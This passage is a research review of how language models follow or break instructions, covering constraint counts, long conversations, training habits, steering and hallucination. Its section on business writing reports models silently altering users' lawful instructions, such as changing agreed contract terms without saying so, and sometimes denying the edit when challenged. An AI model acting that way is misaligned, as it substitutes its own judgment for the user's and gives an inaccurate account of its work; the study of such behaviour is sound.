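For a ban on repeating words, the average score was 78.6% and the pass rate was 28.4%, a gap of 50 points. For a required word, the gap was only 2 points, because there is little room for partial credit when a word is either included or left out. Vasileva interprets a large gap as a sign that the model understood the constraint but didn't follow it throughout the answer.

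Pass rates tended to fall more for constraints with larger gaps as Vasileva added other constraints. The rank correlation between the gap and the trend in the pass rate was a moderate −0.584. This fits the pattern that long lists of constraints lower pass rates more for exact counts than for choices a model can make once.

A high graded score doesn't always show understanding, though. If a model ignores a ban on the letter "k", its text will still contain few words with a "k" and may score well. The letter ban is a clear exception to the trend, because it had a gap of 49 points but kept 95% of its original pass rate at eight or more constraints. Bullet lists are an exception in the other direction, with a gap of only 3 points but a large fall in the pass rate.

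### Planning, correcting and retrying

Vasileva told three models to plan before answering and compared them with the same models given an equal output allowance but no instruction to plan. The plans made almost no difference, which suggests that disorganized writing is not the problem. GPT-5.5 planned every time and did slightly worse, falling below half at seven constraints instead of eight. Raising the output allowance helped more than planning did. With the larger allowance and no planning, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five constraints instead of three.

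Asking models to check and revise their own answers helped the weaker ones most. The share of answers that met every constraint rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, and didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus. These gains are much smaller than those of Jiang and colleagues, whose program gave models the exact word count after each draft. A model that can't count its words reliably while writing may miscount them again when it checks.

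Vasileva also tried generating five answers and counting the prompt as passed if any of them met every constraint. If p is the chance that one answer passes and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts passes is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 67% of the time. By this formula, the largest gains for the three models tested would be 51 to 54 points, but the actual largest gains were 22 to 24. The five answers were nearly always different, yet a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again. Retrying and self-correction each let models handle one or two more constraints before their success rate fell below half.

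### When the constraints arrive over a conversation

Users often add constraints as they go. For example, they ask for a product description, then ask for it to mention the warranty, then ask for a shorter version, and expect the last version to do all of it. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of this from real requests. The half checked by programs has 1,245 conversations, each with four to ten user messages and one to three constraints from IFBench. The first constraint comes in the opening message and any others come later. The tested model writes only the final answer, which has to meet all of them.

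A strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the earlier replies. It then tried the final answer up to eight times, and Xu and colleagues kept the task only if at least one attempt met every constraint, which rules out impossible combinations. Even so, the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 48.4%, and the average was 25.1%.

On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two, and 12.5% with three. Yet the per-constraint rate stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%, without the steady decline that Vasileva found. Three constraints may be too few for the decline to show. The selection of tasks may also hide it, because a set of three hard constraints was less likely to be kept after the eight attempts than a single hard one.

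The chances don't multiply here either. If the three constraints were independent, even the highest per-constraint rate, 40.1%, would give only 6.4% for all three together, about half of the actual figure.

Conversation length made no detectable difference. Models did as well after ten user messages as after four, and met constraints from the opening message as often as those from the last one. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from meeting several constraints at once rather than from remembering them.

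Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6% and Qwen3.5 9B's from 16.0% to 28.0%. By comparison, going from a 4-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion one added only about 7 points. GPT-OSS 120B's score rose from 12.7% at its lowest reasoning setting to 23.1% at its highest. But reasoning also lengthened the Qwen models' output from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

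This is compatible with Vasileva's finding that planning doesn't help. Vasileva gave the comparison group the same output allowance, and at least two of the three models already wrote out their own working. Reasoning also lets a model draft an answer, find a mistake and fix it before the user sees anything, which an outline written in advance doesn't allow.

The other half of ComplexIF has 1,471 tasks whose rubrics cover things like persona, audience and scope. Models met 90.6% of the individual rubric items, but a task has 6.8 items on average, and the share of tasks where a model met every item ranged from 53.0% to 76.5% across models. For tasks with 15 to 20 items, that share averaged 28.3%. A long list of easy instructions can therefore be harder to satisfy completely than one difficult format constraint.

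Those rubric scores depend on the judge. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same answers, and a model's score varied by 5 to 9 points between judges. Claude was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models. The ranking hardly changed, so the scores are still useful for comparing models graded by the same judge.

The error can be much larger when a judge has to decide whether an answer meets many constraints that a program could check. With ten constraints, Harada and colleagues found that GPT-4o, acting as judge, passed 65.7% of answers, while their verifiers passed 21.3%. A study that relied on that judge would have missed most of the decline in compliance as constraints were added.

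### Longer conversations

Ten messages may be too few for models to lose track of their instructions. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran 50-turn conversations using constraints from real chats, such as "all responses must be snarky". Here the model wrote every reply, and an LLM judge checked each one against all the constraints in force. The table compares the share of replies that passed at the first and last turns.

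| When the user states the constraints | Average drop, 11 models | Drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | at most 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, then others up to three | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The 63% exaggerates the effect of time, because those conversations had one constraint at the first turn and three at the last. Conversations that had three constraints from the start are a fairer comparison. When the third constraint was added at turn 11, accuracy fell below the level in that second group, even though the later constraints were more recent. Models seem to follow a constraint less reliably when it is added to an established way of answering than when it is there from the start.

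Some of the decline may come from truncation. When a conversation exceeded a model's input limit, Canaverde and colleagues cut off the earliest part, which could include the only statement of the constraint. Truncation can't explain the 27% drop in the random conversations, where every constraint in force had appeared within the previous 15 turns.

The judge made errors too. In a separate check, it failed 11.5% of answers that met their constraint. If these errors were independent, it would have failed about 30% of answers that met all three constraints. The errors lower scores throughout the conversation, so they probably affect the overall level of the scores more than their decline.

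Accuracy returned to its starting level whenever the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, then fell again, often faster than before. So a model can still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, but the instruction's effect fades over the following turns.

The results probably differ from ComplexIF's for several reasons. SEQUOR's conversations have fifty turns, compared with ten in ComplexIF, and most of its models are small or medium-sized open ones. In SEQUOR, when a model breaks a constraint, that reply stays in the conversation as an example to continue from. In ComplexIF, every model was given the same earlier replies, so one lapse couldn't lead to another.

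*One Battle After Another* (2026) tests models in long conversations where the topics and constraints keep changing. Each conversation ends only when the simulated user runs out of patience. GPT-5 did best, with a stability score of 66.4%, and the differences between models became clearer as conversations went on.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews MMMT-IF, a test in which users asked about images over 20 turns and added constraints along the way. The share of constraints that models met fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the last. Restating all the constraints at the end of the input raised that share by 22.3 points on average, so finding them among the earlier messages was much of the difficulty.

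Adding constraints one at a time can even help when the model is revising a single piece of work. In the coding tasks of *SWE-IF* (2025), models followed more instructions when these arrived over several turns than all at once, by around 8% on one set of tasks. Each turn asked for an edit to existing code, so the model could deal with one instruction and leave the rest alone. In SEQUOR, by contrast, every turn brought a new question, and the model had to apply all the constraints again.

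### The order of constraints

Evidence is mixed for the common tip to put the most important constraint first. Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found almost no relation between a constraint's place in the list and its pass rate. Kutomanov describes a study that gave models lists of three to 20 words to include. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B more often included words from early in the list, while Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B more often included late ones.

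Difficulty may matter more than position alone. *Order Matters* (2025) found that models did better when the constraints were ordered from hard to easy. Models also did better on constraints that got more weight from attention, the mechanism that weights earlier text when a model predicts the next token. Vasileva's result doesn't rule out a benefit from putting the hard constraints first, because a test of position alone wouldn't detect it.

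### Dozens or hundreds of rules

Companies that build products on a language model often give it a long list of standing rules. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested how long such a list can get with a benchmark called IFScale. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words, such as "accountability". Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 included nearly all of the words until the list reached about 150, and then the share they included fell. GPT-4.1's share fell steadily as the list grew, while GPT-4o's fell quickly and then leveled off. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them.

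This rate counts each constraint separately, so reports that meet every constraint would be much rarer. If each of 150 required words had a 99% chance of appearing, a report would contain all of them only 22% of the time. Jaroslawicz and colleagues also retried prompts when the model refused or wrote an incoherent report, which removed some of the worst failures from the results.

With long lists, models mostly left words out instead of using a related form such as "accountable". Most models included words from early in the list more often, and this bias was strongest for lists of 150 to 200 words. Beyond 300 words it weakened, as models began to miss words throughout the list. Some omissions may have come from a lack of space. Given 500 words to include, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word of its report would have had to come from the list.

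Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked models to write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules and counted only the answers that followed every rule. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a given first word, a given closing sentence and no exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
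|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With 80 rules, two models still produced an occasional perfect answer, although Eliav describes the rate as zero for every model by that point. No model produced a perfect answer with 120 rules.

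Each rule also became harder to follow as the list grew. If Claude Sonnet 5 had been as reliable with 40 rules as it was with ten, it would have written a perfect answer 0.938⁴ of the time, or 77%. It did so only 23.8% of the time. This comparison probably understates the drop in reliability, because the five harder rules made up half of the shortest list but only an eighth of the list of 40.

Moving the rules to a different part of the prompt had no consistent effect. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's share by 8.7. Layout mattered little for four of the five models, but with 40 rules, Gemini Flash's share was 18 points lower when the rules were written in prose instead of a plain list. Many of its failed answers contained only a fragment of what looked like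 its private checking of the rules, with no essay. A developer with a long list of rules would therefore have to test the layout on the model they plan to use.

Even when all the rules are of one kind, the number a model can follow depends on how often it has to apply them. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini lists of word substitutions to make in a meaningless text, so that style and content would not affect the results. The model could follow about 37 substitution rules with 95% of its replacements correct, but only about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing.

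### Standing rules in coding projects

AI coding agents work under more rules than most chatbots. The software that runs the agent supplies a system prompt and instructions for each tool, and the project may contain a file of conventions that apply to every change. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 coding tasks with an average of 33 checks each. Three LLM judges read the record of everything the agent did, so a task could fail even if the finished code worked.

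The models passed between 80% and 86% of the individual checks but passed every check on only 10% to 28% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was best on both measures. If its failures had been independent, its 85.6% pass rate would have led it to pass all 33 checks on fewer than 1% of tasks, so the failures must have been heavily concentrated in certain tasks. A developer may therefore see an agent follow every rule in one session and break several in the next.

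Most models did worse in sessions with more turns, though Claude Opus 4.5 didn't. Harder tasks probably take more turns, so the length of the session may not have caused the decline.

Ding and colleagues took tasks that a model had partly failed, added the failed checks to the request and reran the tasks. The share of tasks that passed every check rose from 21.4% to 38.2% for ChatGLM-4.6 and from 38.4% to 45.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Even with this feedback, both models failed at least one check in more than half of the tasks.

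## Why a single clear instruction can lose

A model can break an instruction that is clear, easy to follow and the only one in the prompt. This happens when something else pushes it toward a different answer. Researchers have tested three such influences: habits from training, the pattern of earlier replies in the conversation, and the model's learned preferences about what a good answer contains.

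### Habits from training

Fine-tuning teaches a model conventions as well as skills. The people who write example answers usually produce correct, tidy, well-formatted text, so the model gets little practice at anything else. *Inverse IFEval* tests what happens when a user asks for the opposite. Its builders listed conventions they had seen in fine-tuning data and turned them into eight kinds of unusual instruction:

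- deal with a question that is itself faulty;
- write text with deliberate flaws;
- write code without comments;
- use unconventional formatting;
- give a deliberately wrong answer;
- depart from a fixed way of solving a problem;
- follow an instruction that changes partway through;
- answer as if something false were true.

The test has 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. One kind of prompt asks for advice from several angles but forbids bullet points, lists and paragraph breaks. LLM judges grade the answers, and in a validation check they agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

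GPT-5 scored 73.7 out of 100 on the English prompts, compared with 95.9% on IFEval in the tests by Dong and colleagues. The two tests use different graders and different kinds of task, so the gap of 22 points is only a rough guide to how much habit matters. The change in rankings is more telling. These models moved the most among the 15 that the builders ranked on both tests:

| Model | Rank on IFEval | Rank on *Inverse IFEval* |
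|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, without thinking | 5 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | 9 |
| Kimi K2 | 8 | 12 |
| GLM-4.5 | 11 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 4 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6, with thinking | 12 | 6 |

(The paper's chart puts Qwen3 235B in 13th place, but its text says 15th.)

Some habits are easier to override than others. GPT-4.1 scored 82.9 on leaving comments out of code but 30.8 on giving wrong answers when told to. Claude Opus 4, with thinking switched on, scored 90.3 on giving wrong answers, so the task is possible. Some developers may have trained their models more strongly against false statements, in which case GPT-4.1's low score reflects that training as much as a habit of formatting and style.

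*Inverse IFEval* can't show that fine-tuning caused these failures, because every model it compares had already been fine-tuned. Marchisio and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing Llama 2 before and after its instruction training, which apparently gave the model a habit of answering in English. *Inverse IFEval* also doesn't claim that its prompts are useful in themselves. It compares them to IQ test puzzles, which nobody meets in daily life but which may still measure a general ability.

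### The pattern of earlier replies

A conversation can teach a model to ignore an instruction. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests this. In one version, a user tells the model to translate every question into Russian. The researchers then insert between one and 50 exchanges in which the assistant translates into French instead and the user doesn't object. The user then asks a new question, and a program checks whether the model replies in Russian or French.

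Other versions require a fixed output. For example, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA", but every inserted reply is "EU". The table shows how often some of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over 12 conversation lengths. The switch point is the smallest number of contradicting replies at which a model followed the instruction at most half the time.

| Model | Fixed output: followed | Switch point | Task: followed | Switch point |
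|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | none up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

When the instruction asked for a fixed output, four of the 13 models switched after a single contradicting reply. IFBench scores didn't predict which models would keep from switching for these instructions. For tasks such as translation, models with higher IFBench scores tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.55, but with only 13 models that could be chance.

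On average, models followed 43% of the task instructions and 27% of the fixed-output ones. Tasks differ from fixed outputs in that the model has to use the question and its replies vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller ran two more experiments on three of the models to find out which of these differences mattered.

In the first, the model had to sort each question into "science" or "humanities" and reply with that one word, while the inserted replies all said "economics". Although this task required reading the question, the model switched to the inserted pattern about as easily as when the instruction called for a fixed output. In the second, the model had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random animal, while the inserted replies were about geography. The models kept following this instruction at least as well as they did on the original tasks. So varied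 replies seem to help models keep following the instruction, but engaging with the question doesn't seem to. The varied replies were also longer, though, and the experiments don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of length.

Camassa and Shiller suggest that copying explains the difference. Models contain components called induction heads, which find earlier text that resembles the current text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If "EU" has followed every question so far, the induction heads all make "EU" more likely. When the earlier replies are different French sentences, they have no single continuation to copy. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments measured only the models' replies, not the induction heads.

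Fixed outputs therefore probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary users, whose conversations contain varied replies. The translation result is more relevant to them and fits the decline in SEQUOR's 50-turn conversations, where a model's own mistakes stay in the text as examples.

Models followed instructions far more often when allowed to reason first. With reasoning, Hermes-4 70B's rate rose from 2% to 68% on fixed-output instructions and from 4% to 60% on tasks. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 57% to 92% on tasks and reached about 64% on fixed outputs, though the paper gives both 10% and 17% as the fixed-output rate without reasoning.

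The reasoning also shows that some switches aren't blind copying. After 43 French translations, Hermes-4's reasoning identified the conflict, went back and forth, and concluded that the user had probably meant French, which is not an absurd guess about someone who has accepted 43 French replies. But misreading the user can't explain another conversation, in which the reasoning concluded that the model should correct the earlier mistake and answer "USA", and the model then answered "EU".

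The content of the instruction mattered too. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-output instructions 87% of the time when the required text fitted the facts or its training, such as "The earth is round" or "I love being helpful", and 6% of the time when the text contradicted them. Most models showed a much smaller gap, or none. Even Claude's gap almost disappeared when the task was to express a like or dislike of being helpful within a longer answer, and Kimi K2 followed the "dislike" version of that task far more often.

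### The model's own preferences

In business writing, a model may replace what the user asked for with something it has learned to treat as better. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful work orders from 12 business areas, such as drafting negotiated payment terms, writing an HR policy or updating an internal API. A model could suggest changes if it kept them clearly separate from the draft. AlShikh counted a silent override when the model weakened or altered the instruction without flagging the change. For example, it would be a silent override if a company had agreed to 90-day payment terms and the model wrote 60 days into the contract without saying so.

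Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode 42.8% of the orders and Claude Fable 5.2 overrode 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, and the highest among them were Gemini 4 Neon at 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%. The two Claude rates are probably slightly low because they include missing answers as non-overrides. Among completed answers, the rates were 46.3% for Opus and 35.8% for Fable.

The gap was widest in four areas:

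| Area | Two Claude models | Other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Human resources | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Finance and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |

The two Claude models averaged 36.2% across all 12 areas, so their rates in the other eight must have been far lower. A careless document can do real harm in these four areas, which suggests that the models were making drafts more cautious.

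The gap between models is too large to be chance, but the rates depend on what the grader counts as an override. A changed payment term clearly qualifies, but a standard legal notice that the user didn't ask for is harder to classify. Such cases may be one reason the other 13 models also had a high rate on legal work. A grader who treats every added caveat as an override would penalize a cautious writing style most. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the results don't show whether a second attempt would have produced the same change.

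AlShikh then challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides over four turns. Claude admitted to substituting its own judgment in 75.4% of these cases, and deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats in 20.0%. The admissions are weak evidence about the cause. Breunig (2026) warns in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. A model writes its explanation afterward, when the user has just accused it, and is likely to agree with the user whatever the real cause was.

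Habit could also produce many of these overrides. A model may add standard protections just because most contracts and HR policies have them. Asking for unusually cautious terms as well as unusually bold ones could help distinguish habit from a preference for caution. A model acting from habit should change both toward the usual wording, while a model that prefers caution should change only the bold ones. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes silent overrides to alignment training, the further training meant to make a model helpful and safe, which could instill either the habit or the preference.

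Developers can also weaken a model's work without telling the user. Breunig quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which described hidden safeguards that would limit how well the model helped with some AI research, for example by modifying the prompt. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism. Such safeguards wouldn't explain changes to an HR policy, but they show that when a model falls short without saying so, the user can't always attribute it to the model's preferences.

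An open objection is less of a problem because the user can see it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave six models 100 prompts that told them to suppress their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did the task while objecting to the instruction in 17 cases and refused in eight. GPT-5 objected in five and refused in 16. The other four models produced one refusal in total.

### Signals inside the model

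If a model's internal state showed that it was about to break an instruction, software could warn the user or try to correct the model before it answered. The simplest way to predict a failure is to ask the model whether it will follow the instruction. Camassa and Shiller did this just before the final question in their fixed-output conversations, and the models' predictions were right 83.5% of the time. That is only about 10 percentage points better than always predicting failure, which would have been right about 73% of the time because the models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials.

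Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction in 13.8% of trials but followed it in 93.1%. Asking for a prediction also changed how often models followed the instruction. GPT-5.2 followed it 10.0% of the time normally and 33.3% after making a prediction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 41.2% to 14.0%.

Researchers can instead read the internal state directly, usually by training a small program called a probe to extract information from it. Heo and colleagues found in 2024 that models internally represent information that correlates with whether they follow instructions, according to *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The result seems to depend on which tokens are probed. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) probed models on five yes-or-no judgment tasks while varying the prompts. At the tokens of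 the text being judged, information about the task hardly changed and correlated only weakly with the model's behavior. At the answer tokens, it varied substantially. A warning system that monitors only the input tokens would therefore probably miss many failures.

Steering goes a step further and changes the internal state. In the simplest version, researchers run the model on n questions, with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase", and average the difference between the two internal states:

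v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(questionᵢ with instruction) − h(questionᵢ alone)]

Here h is the model's internal state at a chosen layer, written as a list of numbers. When the model answers a new question, the researchers add a multiple of v to its state:

new state = h + αv

A larger α pushes the model harder toward the behavior, but too much can damage the rest of the answer.

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several steering methods on five constraints: using only lowercase, writing one sentence, avoiding commas, ending with a question and ending with "Hope this helps!" They took the steering direction from 1,014 questions and tested it on 1,014 others. Putting the instruction in the prompt worked better than every steering method on all three models.

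This is strong evidence against using steering as a substitute for instructions. But Cai and colleagues left the instruction out of the prompt when they steered, so they didn't test whether steering could make a model follow an instruction that is in the prompt and that it would otherwise break. Heo and colleagues raised compliance by shifting the model's internal state in certain directions, and Kwon and colleagues describe similar gains in other work from changing how much attention the model gives to parts of the prompt.

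*Who is In Charge?* gives a reason to be careful with gains from steering. Its experiments put a developer's instruction in conflict with a user's and tried to steer the model toward the developer's. Steering raised compliance, but with whichever instruction the model already seemed to favor, and even steering in a random direction raised it. Steering experiments therefore need a random direction as a comparison. Without one, researchers may credit the chosen direction with an effect that almost any disturbance would have. And if steering mostly strengthens the instruction the model already favors, it won't help a developer whose instruction the model is ignoring.

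The strongest evidence for editing a model's internals is still the neuron edit that reduced language confusion in Llama 3 8B, but that edit targeted a single, well-understood failure.

### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning before answering usually helps when the most natural answer is the wrong one. Besides the gains that Camassa and Shiller found, it raised scores on ComplexIF and on *Inverse IFEval*. These are the English *Inverse IFEval* scores for the two versions of Qwen3 235B:

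| Kind of instruction | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong answer | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| Unconventional formatting | 21.7 | 57.9 |
| Text with deliberate flaws | 35.7 | 56.6 |
| Answer as if something false were true | 51.9 | 68.5 |
| Instruction that changes partway | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Code without comments | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| Departure from a fixed way of solving a problem | 46.8 | 40.3 |
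| Faulty question | 34.8 | 5.9 |
| All | 40.3 | 54.2 |

*Inverse IFEval* argues that thinking gives the model room to interpret an odd request, plan the answer and catch mistakes in a draft. The largest gains came on instructions where the model has to suppress an automatic response, which fits this explanation. The versions with and without thinking may also differ in their training, so thinking may not account for all of the difference.

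Faulty questions are an exception. The thinking version also did worse on them in Chinese, scoring 17.0 compared with 45.2, and the smaller Qwen3 30B showed the same drop in both languages. Perhaps training a model to reach a final answer makes it more likely to try to answer a question that it should have corrected.

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) found that reasoning can lower compliance with ordinary constraints too. The 15 models it tested paid less attention to the constraints while writing an answer if they had reasoned first. The reasoning may fill the context with the content of the task and crowd out a simple rule about the answer's form. The remedy that worked best across tests was a trained classifier, a small program that decides for each prompt whether the model should reason. Asking the model to review its answer helped mainly with larger models and simple instructions.

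*The Instruction Gap* (2026) concludes from business tasks that reasoning significantly improves compliance, but its numbers show this less clearly. The 13 models it tested had between 660 and 1,330 violations each. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 756 and o4-mini had 812, but DeepSeek-R1 had 1,061 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking had 1,094, both in the worse half of the range. The models also differ in ways other than reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Tests that switch reasoning on and off in the same model are better evidence, and they suggest that reasoning helps most when an instruction conflicts with the model's habits or the context. Reasoning helps little with a simple constraint that the model would have met anyway, and the model can lose track of the constraint while reasoning.

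Reasoning models are also bad at following instructions about their reasoning. Kwon and colleagues gave six open models 300 math, science and common-sense questions, each with one instruction that a program could check. The instructions were to use a particular language, stay within a word limit, end with a disclaimer, write in JSON or capital letters, or avoid commas. The instruction applied to the final answer in one run and to the reasoning in the other. On average, the models complied 57.3% of the time in their answers but only 15.6% in their reasoning. The best model, Qwen3 235B, scored 78.7% and 25.0%.

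The easiest instruction to follow while reasoning was which language to use. Every model complied more than 27% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 always did. No model reasoned in JSON or in capital letters, although GPT-OSS 120B used JSON in 75% of its answers when told to.

Kwon and colleagues set each word limit so that 20% of the model's ordinary reasoning traces would already fit, so a model that ignored the limit would still pass about a fifth of the time. Very low limits can be self-defeating. When told to reason in fewer than five words, DeepSeek-R1 began by restating the instruction, which took more than five words.

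As with language mixing, a likely cause is that training rewards the final answer and not the steps. Harder questions also seemed to make models less likely to follow reasoning instructions. All six models followed them more often on the question sets they answered more accurately. The correlation reached 0.863 for Qwen3 235B, but the evidence is weak because there were only five question sets per model.

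A developer who asked any of the models in *ReasonIF* for the steps in JSON, so that a program could check them, would have got nothing the program could read. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

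## How instruction failures and hallucination are connected

The claim that instruction failures and hallucination are connected can mean three things. The first is that breaking an instruction is a kind of hallucination. The second is that models which break more instructions also make more things up. The third is that a model tends to do both in the same reply. The first depends only on how hallucination is defined, but the other two have to be tested by experiment.

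### Is a broken instruction a hallucination?

Huang and colleagues count broken instructions as hallucination, as do the *HAD* categories. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the label to answers that violate an explicit constraint, even when the model has the right knowledge and reasons correctly. One of its prompts asks why a 32-gram serving of unsalted almonds has 396 calories and tells the model not to use commas, so an accurate answer containing a comma would count as a hallucination.

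Checking a constraint reveals little about whether a response is true, as the same prompt shows. Its figure of 396 calories is impossible, since even 32 grams of pure fat has only about 290. The check would pass a response that invents a reason for the figure without using commas and fail one that corrects the figure but uses a comma.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input. They treat factual accuracy as a separate matter, which leads to some surprising verdicts:

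- A model whose training data ends in 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 this is wrong, but it isn't a hallucination, because it matches the training data.
- A user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore that doesn't exist, and the model describes its collection of novels. This is a hallucination, because nothing in the training data supports it.
- A document says that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. The user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. This is true, but it is a hallucination, because it contradicts the input.

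The Mars case is also a failure to follow an instruction, since the user asked what the document says, so instruction failures and hallucination overlap even under the narrow definition. But Bang and colleagues have no category for an accurate answer that is too long or in the wrong format. They list difficult instructions as a possible cause of hallucination.

Wu and colleagues, however, count a similar answer as a failure. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a passage that names Paris as Albert Einstein's birthplace, and asked where he was born. The model's reasoning included the correct answer, Ulm in Germany, but it answered Paris because that was the answer in the passage. The wording may explain the difference, because only the Olympics question specified the document's answer. Even so, a model that always answers from the supplied text would do well on the Olympics question and badly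 on the Einstein one.

The broad definition is useful for counting every answer that a user couldn't rely on, but it groups together failures with different remedies. A short program can find an extra comma, but someone has to look up a citation to discover that it is invented. Bang and colleagues make a similar argument for separating hallucination from factual accuracy. A model that declines to answer when uncertain will hallucinate less without gaining any knowledge, while access to outside documents can make it more accurate.

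The narrow definition of hallucination as fabrication, meaning invented content presented as fact, is better for testing whether hallucination and instruction-following failures are linked. If every broken instruction counts as a hallucination, models that break more instructions hallucinate more by definition. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures.

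### Do the same models fail at both?

Wu and colleagues tested 24 models on 9,448 items, each aimed at one of four kinds of error:

- knowledge errors, where the model gets a fact wrong or confuses two people with the same name;
- missing knowledge, where the model can't know the answer and should say so, as with a question about what a diplomat said in a closed meeting;
- reasoning errors, where the model has the facts it needs but combines them wrongly;
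- instruction errors, where the model breaks a constraint on length, language, format or wording.

They ranked the models on each kind of error and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks, and n is the number of models. A ρ of 1 means that the two rankings are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The published error rates give these values:

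| Rankings compared | ρ |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning errors | 0.68 |
| Missing knowledge and reasoning errors | 0.48 |
| Knowledge errors and missing knowledge | 0.46 |
| Missing knowledge and instruction errors | 0.38 |
| Reasoning and instruction errors | 0.38 |
| Knowledge and instruction errors | 0.26 |

Rankings on knowledge errors agreed least with rankings on instruction errors (ρ = 0.26). With 24 models, ρ must reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so this result is compatible with no relationship. Some positive correlation would be unsurprising even without a special link between the two, because small, weak models tend to do badly at most things. Llama 3 8B, for example, had the most instruction errors and was among the worst six models on knowledge.

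The figure is also sensitive to one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fourth-lowest rate of instruction errors but ranked 21st on knowledge, partly because it scored only 32.5% on a small set of questions about law, crime and the military, where every other model scored at least 80%. That low score looks more like a problem with refusals or grading than a gap in its knowledge. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, ρ would be about 0.34.

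Some of the instruction scores are also odd. On tasks that required JSON with a given structure, Llama 3.3 70B passed 90.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27.8%. A strict verifier that rejects any text around the JSON could explain much of that gap. The results therefore give little support to the idea that models that break instructions also get facts wrong, but they don't rule out a moderate link.

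Wu and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the pretrained model, the standard version tuned to follow instructions, and one they trained on worked solutions to school math problems.

| Error rate | Pretrained | Tuned to follow instructions | Trained on math reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction errors | 35.3% | 33.8% | 61.9% |
| Knowledge errors | 43.2% | 38.6% | 67.0% |
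| Missing knowledge | 12.0% | 11.8% | 29.6% |
| Math errors | 95.0% | 95.2% | 89.1% |

The math training made the model slightly better at math and much worse at everything else. Instruction errors and knowledge errors rose together, but this doesn't mean one caused the other. A model trained only on math solutions may start answering every question in that style, which would independently break format rules and produce wrong facts. The comparison also covers only one small model and one training set.

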